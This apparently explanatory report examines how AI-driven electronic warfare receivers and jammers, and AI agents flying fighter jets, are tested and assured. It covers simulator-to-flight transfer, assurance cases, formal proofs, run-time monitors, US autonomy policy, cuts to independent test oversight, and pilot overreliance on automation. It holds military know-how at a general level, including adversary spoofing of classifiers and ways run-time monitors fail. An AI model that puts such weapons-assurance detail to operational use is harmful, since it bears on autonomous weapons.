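L3Harris and Shield AI tried an AI-driven EW system in simulation and then in flight, which is closer to a before-and-after comparison. The system combines L3Harris's DiSCO software, which gathers signals from several aircraft into one picture of the electromagnetic spectrum, with Shield AI's Hivemind, which flies drones and decides where they should go.

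The simulated test took place in February 2026. According to DefenseMirror's *L3Harris, Shield AI Demo Autonomous Electronic Warfare Capability*, DiSCO combined threat information from several drones in real time, and the Hivemind-controlled drones identified safe areas and manoeuvred accordingly. The demonstration included Green Wolf, an L3Harris EW drone that can also carry out electronic attack. L3Harris (2026) said the environment replicated real-world conditions, and planned flights with actual radio emitters later in the year.

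L3Harris (2026) announced on 16 July that it and Shield AI had completed the first DiSCO flight test. Green Wolf flew on a live range with Hivemind on board. The companies report that drones detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. Unmanned Airspace's *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first DiSCO flight test* explains that the software sent later drones along a safer route. RBC-Ukraine, also relying on L3Harris, adds that a small radio payload called Deceptor helped recognise unknown emitters.

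The flight shows that the software and radio equipment could work together outside the laboratory. This is useful evidence because a simulator can easily make integration look simpler than it is. But the public accounts of the trial do not include the share of emitters that the drones detected, the error in their estimated positions or the number of false alarms. They also omit how often the new route was safer and how these results compared with February's.

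Rerouting is also easier to assess than jamming, because testers know where they put the emitters and can calculate whether the new route avoids them. Success at rerouting would therefore be weak evidence that the same aircraft could choose an effective jamming signal.

### AI agents in fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified US F-16 whose flight-control system can imitate other aircraft. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI agents trained in simulators first flew it in December 2022. They began with simulated opponents and weapons, so the aircraft was the only real part of each engagement. The programme's researchers reported some differences from the simulator's results but no major problems.

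In September 2023 the X-62A manoeuvred at close range against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That figure does not separate corrections for simulator errors from other changes. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI, but according to DARPA they did not have to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won.

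In 2025 Sweden's Saab tested AI at longer distances by flying an agent called Centaur, from the German company Helsing, on its Gripen E fighter. The agent flew three times between 28 May and 3 June, and on the last flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot was on board throughout. The companies reported that the agent transferred successfully from the simulator to the aircraft, but they gave no success rate to compare with the simulator's.

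Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, dated November 2026, reports a newer trial with agents that Saab developed itself. The agents trained for millions of simulated flight hours, then controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Saab emphasises that it could install the software on an operational fighter without building an experimental aircraft. It plans to fly the agents in a wider range of scenarios.

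Saab says the trial validated the agents' ability to fight beyond visual range under real flight conditions, which is a broad claim without published results. It does not say how many engagements the agents flew or won, whether the opponents were real aircraft, or what changes the agents needed after leaving the simulator. It says safety and control were part of development from the start, but does not describe the safeguards used in flight.

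In all these trials, agents trained mainly in simulation flew real fighters through complex manoeuvres. None of the published results compares win rates in the simulator and in the air, so the size of any loss in performance is unknown.

### Why flying may transfer more easily than electronic warfare

Engineers can measure their own aircraft's mass and engine thrust, and they can compare its simulated response to a control movement with instrumented flights. The aerodynamics stay the same after an AI has been trained on them. An opponent's radar is harder to measure, and its operators can change its signals to stop an AI from recognising them.

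Feedback also helps an agent tolerate small errors in the flight model. Suppose a control setting turns the simulated aircraft at 10 degrees a second but the real one at only 9. An agent that held this setting for 18 seconds without checking its heading would turn 162 degrees instead of 180, while one that monitored its heading would notice the shortfall within a second or two and turn more sharply. The aircraft's ordinary flight-control computer may correct the error before the agent has to.

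A waveform recogniser usually gets no such correction. If it labels a missile radar as harmless, the next pulse may not reveal the mistake. A jammer gets feedback, but it is ambiguous because a radar that stops transmitting may have handed tracking of the aircraft to another radar.

Flight control learned in simulation does not always transfer well to real aircraft. Near a stall, airflow can change abruptly, and a small error in the model may become a large one. Delays in the controls can also make an agent overcorrect, because it responds to where the aircraft was a moment ago. Engineers can often find these problems by starting with gentle manoeuvres and expanding the tested conditions step by step. But an EW system may meet an unfamiliar signal that has no milder version to test first.

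Air combat also contains both kinds of problem. An agent that turns and climbs perfectly can still lose if its opponent's jamming gives it a false position. This matters more beyond visual range, where the agent relies on sensors and data links to locate the enemy. The X-62A's early flights with simulated opponents tested whether flying skill transferred from the simulator, but largely avoided this problem. The Gripen E trials may have tested more of it, depending on what the opponent's sensors and jammers were doing, which Saab has not published.

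### Evidence from combat

Combat involves real opponents but seldom allows a controlled comparison. If an aircraft returns safely after jamming a radar, the jamming may have saved it, or the radar crew may never have intended to fire. Armed forces also have a reason to keep failures secret, because publishing a weakness helps the enemy.

JED's *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band Moves from Development to Deployment* (2025) reports that the jammer has been used in combat, first in support of Air Force operations, and includes the heading "Combat-Proven Performance". The article shows that the Navy was willing to use the jammer in combat, but it gives no measurement of how well the jamming worked.

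An opponent's signals may be able to confuse conventional identification software. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, repeats a 2023 account in which Russian S-300 air-defence systems supposedly misled F-35 pilots near Russia's border. The story is third-hand and gives no technical details, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, it concerns the aircraft's software before the Project Overwatch flight and does not show how an AI would have performed.

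The best-known figures from Ukraine concern Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell that is neither an EW system nor AI-driven. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, said in written testimony to Congress in March 2024 that the shell initially hit its targets about 70% of the time, but that the rate fell to 6% within six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming.

Patt's testimony does not include the underlying records, and other conditions may have changed during those six weeks. Both figures come from combat, so the drop is not a sim-to-real gap, but it shows how quickly a valid early result can become outdated. An accurate test against the first week's jamming could still have been a very poor predictor of performance in the seventh.

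An AI-driven system might recover faster if engineers can retrain it between missions, as Lockheed Martin did between flights. It might also give the opponent a new way to attack, by sending misleading signals for the system to learn from. The public evidence from Ukraine does not show which effect would be larger, because no documented case tracks how an AI-driven EW system performed as its opponent adapted.

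## What other evidence is needed before such a system is fielded and relied on?

Officials must decide whether to field a new system before it has any combat record, so they have to weigh several kinds of incomplete evidence. An assurance case organizes that evidence into what Tate defines as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a defined operational context. ISO/IEC 15026-2, an international standard he cites, calls for a main claim about the system, supporting claims, evidence for them, and an explicit list of assumptions.

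Engineers write separate cases for safety, cybersecurity and reliability. In cognitive EW, one false signal from an opponent could breach security, cause a reliability fault and make the mission fail, and each team might leave the problem to the others. Tate argues that a convincing case must address every input through which an opponent, the environment or a teammate could make the system fail, including the system's stored data and training data.

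He recommends starting with the argument and working backwards to the test equipment. If the argument depends on showing that a classifier recognises a radar by its waveform and not by some quirk, testers will need recordings of values inside the network. The receiver must then have a way to export them, which is much easier to include in the original design than to add later.

### An assurance case for one receiver

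Suppose an air force wants to field a cognitive radar warning receiver that labels signals for the pilot and does no jamming. Its main claim might be:

*On this aircraft, in region R, with at most 200,000 pulses arriving each second, software version 4 labels a radar of 12 listed types as harmless in no more than 1% of encounters.*

A different antenna, a denser environment or a retrained network would fall outside this claim, and commanders would have to know that. The main claim rests on six supporting claims:

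| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What simulation cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The simulator reproduces the features the classifier uses | Replay of reserved flights through the receiver and its twin | Recordings of the real radars |
| 2. The error rate is at most 1% | Random simulated encounters with known labels | Knowledge of what aircraft will meet in region R |
| 3. The receiver detects conditions outside the claim | Overload tests, and signals invented by a separate team | An opponent's secret modes |
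| 4. The older library software then takes over | Proof of the switching logic, and forced handovers | Faults in the installed hardware |
| 5. Pilots use the labels well | Trials with crews | Behaviour in real danger |
| 6. Version 4 is still installed and region R has not changed | Software checks and records from service | Current signals from the region |

Claim 2 shows how much the simulated evidence depends on claim 1. With 3,000 simulated encounters and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, which leaves 0.9 percentage points for any difference between the simulator and the field. By the formula given earlier, the total variation distance between them can be at most 0.009. At that distance, even the best detector would correctly tell real encounters from simulated ones only 50.45% of the time. Hardly any simulator will meet that standard for complete signals, so the engineers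 would have to show that most of the differences do not affect the classifier.

The training data need checking too. Tate compares this to validating a simulator, because the examples must be representative and their labels correct and complete. If an analyst had mislabelled one of the 12 radars as a weather radar, the classifier would learn the mistake, and any test using the same labels would score the wrong answer as correct.

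The case for the main claim can be rather weak even if each of its six supporting claims looks solid, because the main claim fails if any one of them is false. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 26% if they are independent, and could be as high as 30% if they are not.

Engineers can strengthen the case for a system with a second line of evidence. Suppose simulation would wrongly pass a bad receiver 10% of the time, and so would hardware-in-the-loop testing. If their errors were unrelated, both would pass it only 1% of the time. But the two methods probably use the same threat models, and a mistake in those would affect both results, so the combined rate could be close to 10%. Testing the receiver against recordings of real radars would be a more independent check.

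### Live tests and records from service

Live flights include the installed antenna, real propagation and faults that nobody thought to model, but there are too few of them to establish the 1% error rate. Testers would need 299 independent encounters without a mistake to show that rate with 95% confidence, or 473 if they allowed one mistake. At ten independent encounters per flight, 299 would take 30 flights, and the range may not have the radars needed.

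The testers would learn more by using a few flights to check the assumptions in the case. For instance, they could fly at the highest pulse density the range can produce and see whether the receiver and its twin start to fail at the same point. If the range can produce only 20,000 pulses a second, the case has no live evidence for densities between that and its stated limit of 200,000.

After fielding, analysts can replace some of their guesses about the field distribution with records of which radars crews meet and how often. A rise in the share of "unknown" labels from 2% to 6% could be an early sign that region R has changed.

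But in service, analysts often cannot check whether an identification was correct. If a fleet logs 10,000 identifications and analysts can confirm the true emitter in only 600, all of them correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.5%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 confirmed identifications would support. The 0.5% bound holds only if the 600 are a random sample, and analysts can probably confirm familiar radars most easily. Peacetime records also contain no wartime reserve modes. In combat, an aircraft lost because of a wrong label may never return its recording, so the surviving records would understate the error rate.

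### Formal methods and run-time monitors

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property for every input in a defined set. A toy network can show how. It takes two measurements of a signal, a and b, computes a score, and labels the signal a missile radar if the score is above zero:

s = 2 · max(0, a − b) − 0.4

Suppose the receiver measures a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, and each value could be wrong by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.7 and 0.9, b lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and their difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score therefore lies between 0.2 and 1.0, so no error of that size can change the label. This calculation covers every input in those ranges, including any narrow weak spot that sampled tests would miss. If the errors can reach 0.2, the score ranges from −0.2 to 1.4, and the label could change.

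This simple method is less useful in a large network because it treats the values in each layer as if they varied independently. The calculated range therefore widens from layer to layer and may include zero even when the real score never reaches it. More precise methods need much more computation.

The engineer also has to define the set of inputs the proof covers. It is easy to specify that each measurement is wrong by at most 0.1, but harder to specify every form this radar's signal could take after reflecting off hills. A proof based on the first definition may be correct and still not cover the signals that arrive in the field. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accordingly presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

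Proofs are easier for the conventional software around the AI. Engineers may be able to prove that a jammer's output filter always blocks a protected band, or that at least one of the AI and the library software is always running in the receiver. Tate also lists research on formal checks of how people and automation interact. Such a check could reveal, for example, that the same amber light means both "unknown radar" and "receiver fault", which require different responses from the pilot.

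A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates and switches to a fallback when something looks wrong. It can catch problems that testers did not foresee, but Tate warns that its interactions with the main software add complexity and need separate tests. Suppose the monitor switches to the library whenever the AI's confidence drops below 80%. With a noisy signal, confidence might swing between 79% and 81%, and the label on the display would flicker between two answers. Engineers could fix this by switching to the library at 70% and back to the AI only at 90%, but then the AI would stay in control if its confidence fell to 75%, which the original rule did not allow.

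A monitor that relies on the AI's own confidence misses mistakes the AI makes confidently. A separate monitor avoids this problem only if it fails on different signals than the AI does, which is doubtful if both learned from the same simulated data.

### Which approval rules apply?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

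The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as missiles and bombs. It exempts autonomous weapons from the senior review if they apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment and not to people. Jamming a radar seems to qualify, but the exemption does not mention EW and refers to a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, so the table is an interpretation.

| EW function | Probable treatment |
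|---|---|
| AI labels signals and a person decides what to do | No senior review, since the system is semi-autonomous or not a weapon |
| AI chooses and transmits jamming against a radar | Covered by the directive, but exempt from senior review |
| AI runs sensors on an unarmed drone | Not covered |
| AI jams from a drone with no other weapon | Unclear, since the drone is unarmed only if a jammer is not a weapon |
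| AI attacks an opponent's computers by radio | Not covered if it counts as a cyberspace capability |
| AI selects a radar and fires a missile at it | Senior review, unless a defensive exemption applies |

A jammer exempt from senior review still has to meet the directive's other requirements. Its developers must test it rigorously enough to be confident that it will work in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents who take practicable countermeasures. This standard is very hard to meet in EW because there are few validated models of adaptive opponents. The directive also requires further testing when changes to the system or its surroundings make it necessary, and makes DOT&E responsible for data-collection standards after fielding.

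The directive's guidelines are meant to prevent failures that could lead to unintended engagements, such as a weapon attacking the wrong target. A jammer can cause something similar by disrupting friendly radios. But a cognitive receiver's worst mistake may be to leave its own aircraft undefended, a failure the directive covers much less. Evidence that the receiver won't fail this way has to come mainly from ordinary developmental and operational testing.

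The February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which looks for faults while engineers can still change the design. It advises test teams to join a project early, make sure its requirements are testable, and help shape how crews will use the system. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, because testers can treat it like any other software. The guidebook would therefore cover a learned recogniser but not a threat library. The Department of Defense says later editions will discuss reinforcement learning more fully, so developers of jammers that learn by trial and reward currently have less guidance than developers of classifiers.

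Manual 5000.101 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and is a companion to the simulation manual described earlier. Both manuals set requirements, but GAO points out that programmes are generally free to ignore guidance like the guidebook.

The directive is due to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and no new text seems to have appeared by early October. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress is also working on legislation.

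In 2021 NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The US directive applies five similar principles but adds named officials, exemptions and testing duties, details that NATO leaves to each member.

Britain has long used safety cases for military equipment, but they can miss fatal dangers. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the writers of the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. The Nimrod was a conventional aircraft, but the writers of a safety case for cognitive EW could make the same mistake if they assumed a simulator was accurate because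 everyone already trusted it.

### Should the money go to simulators or flights?

Advocates of simulation argue that only a simulator can offer enough threats, keep the system's responses secret and repeat a test thousands of times. Much of the evidence supports them. The F-35 needed the JSE because no range had a dense enough threat, and the Air Force will not reveal all of EPAWSS's capabilities in outdoor tests. Army testers told GAO that their digital vehicle ranges let them run far more repetitions than a physical range, including in weather that may not occur on the day of a live test. That advantage applies to EW too.

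Sceptics reply that enthusiasts have oversold digital models and that the money should go to operational tests. The Joint Simulation Environment's (JSE) delays and missing threat models support this view, as do the inconsistent results for EPAWSS, the F-15's electronic warfare system.

The disagreement is partly about which uncertainty the money would reduce. Suppose a receiver succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, with a random error of 0.1 percentage points and a possible systematic error of 10 points. A hundred times as many runs would cut the random error to 0.01 points but leave the systematic error unchanged. A few well-instrumented flights might halve the systematic error, which would be a better use of the money. But if the range has only old radars, more flights would mainly show how the receiver handles those. New emitters for the range, or intelligence to improve the threat models,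 would then be worth more than extra runs or flights.

Both sides need flight tests as well as a simulator, because flights are needed to validate the simulator and testers can say little about threats the range lacks without one. The sceptics' case is strongest when a programme pays for a simulator by cutting the flights that would validate it.

Current policy makes it hard to strike this balance. GAO found that the department's policies on developmental and operational testing do not specify whether testers should have access to a weapon's digital twin. It also reviewed eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that their plans implemented the recommended practices, which include involving testers early and using digital twins. Air Force and Navy officials said that testers rely on individual programmes for funding, so a programme with a small budget may be unable to afford digital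 tools. A shared EW simulator could be underfunded as a result, because every programme benefits from it and each has a reason to let another pay.

GAO took its recommended practices from leading companies, which seldom have to test a product against an opponent that hides its signals. Its findings are good evidence that the Pentagon uses digital tools unevenly, but they do not show that more digital testing would make EW results more accurate.

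### Fewer independent reviewers

The people who build a system usually write its assurance case, so someone else has to look for the weak points. For major US weapons, much of this work falls to DOT&E, which has lost most of its civilian posts since May 2025. GAO gives the number of authorised posts in each area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
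| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Airborne and shipboard EW presumably fall mainly under the air and naval areas, which have recovered much less than cyber and space. According to Military Times, the reorganisation also abolished the directorate responsible for emerging technologies.

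Hegseth estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In the memo ordering them, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. He later said in a speech that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This argument has some force in EW, where an opponent can change its signals in weeks and a perfectly tested system may arrive too late. GAO also acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes.

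Critics reply that the services have an interest in presenting their own programmes favourably. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says Congress regards DOT&E as an honest broker whose reports balance the services' accounts. The manufacturer's and DOT&E's contrasting accounts of the EPAWSS test are a good example.

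GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes, which include much of EW. Staff also worried that the services might use a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational tests. Military Times reports that in February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on that route. A cognitive EW system developed this way could reach crews without any independent office examining its assurance case.

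These findings come mostly from interviews with the remaining staff, who have a personal interest in the office's size but also know best what they no longer have time to check. With fewer reviewers, it would also be harder to identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts.

### When should crews overrule the system?

A receiver that passes every technical test can still serve its crew poorly if they trust it too much or too little. Tate therefore wants testers to measure operators' trust and its effect on the team's performance. He adds that traditional testing has relied on the operator's training and common sense, a safeguard that autonomous software may partly remove.

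In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had help from a computer that was highly but not perfectly reliable. People without the computer did better at monitoring than people with it. Those with the computer missed events when it gave no prompt. They also followed its wrong advice, even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

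An aid can also be too inaccurate to help. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. Neither paper tested EW crews, and 70% is not a safe pass mark for a warning receiver. The right threshold depends on how well the crew would do without the aid and how serious each kind of mistake is.

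Accuracy also changes the value of overruling the aid. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the pilot corrects, and w the share of its correct labels that the pilot wrongly rejects. Their combined accuracy is:

(1 − e)(1 − w) + e · c

Suppose a pilot corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct labels.

| AI alone | AI with this pilot |
|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% |
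| 90% | 91.5% |
| 99% | 94.7% |

The same pilot greatly improves a poor aid but makes an excellent one worse. To improve on the 99% aid, the pilot would have to reject fewer than about 0.6% of its correct labels. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally. If treating a missile radar as harmless is far worse than a false alarm, a pilot may be right to reject a "harmless" label on fairly weak evidence.

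Simulators let crews safely practise deciding when to overrule the AI, but an accurate AI rarely makes a mistake for them to catch. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a trainee who sees 200 labels has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. Instructors can insert mistakes deliberately, but they then have to explain that mistakes are much rarer in service.

The inserted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. In Joly and colleagues' experiment with communications signals, the network gave many different real signals the same few labels. A simulator that inserted random mistakes with low confidence scores would teach crews to watch the score, which would not help them if the AI were confidently wrong in the field. Trainers could check for this by teaching two groups with different kinds of error and then testing both on a third kind, taken from range recordings. If neither group noticed it, they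 would have learned to recognise little beyond the training errors.

A pilot may have time to overrule a label in one encounter but not the same label in another. Suppose a missile is launched from 30 km away and travels at 1,000 metres a second, so it arrives after 30 seconds. If the receiver needs five seconds to label the guidance radar and the aircraft needs ten to evade, the pilot has 15 seconds to notice the label, compare it with other displays and disagree. If the missile is launched from 15 km away, the pilot has no time to do so. These figures assume that the radar gives no earlier warning.

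Nobody can review each choice made by a jammer that reacts to individual pulses. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, a pilot who reacts in half a second is 500 pulses late. People can still switch autonomous functions on and off during a mission, and the Department of Defense requires clear procedures for this, but people must make most other choices beforehand. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* argues for building human control into autonomous weapons instead of relying on definitions. In a jammer, this could mean fixed limits on frequency, power, area and time, which engineers can test and in some cases prove.

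Crews also need to practise switching the AI off, which is risky because the aircraft then depends on a threat library that may lack some of the region's radars. The pilot should know before take-off which ones are missing.
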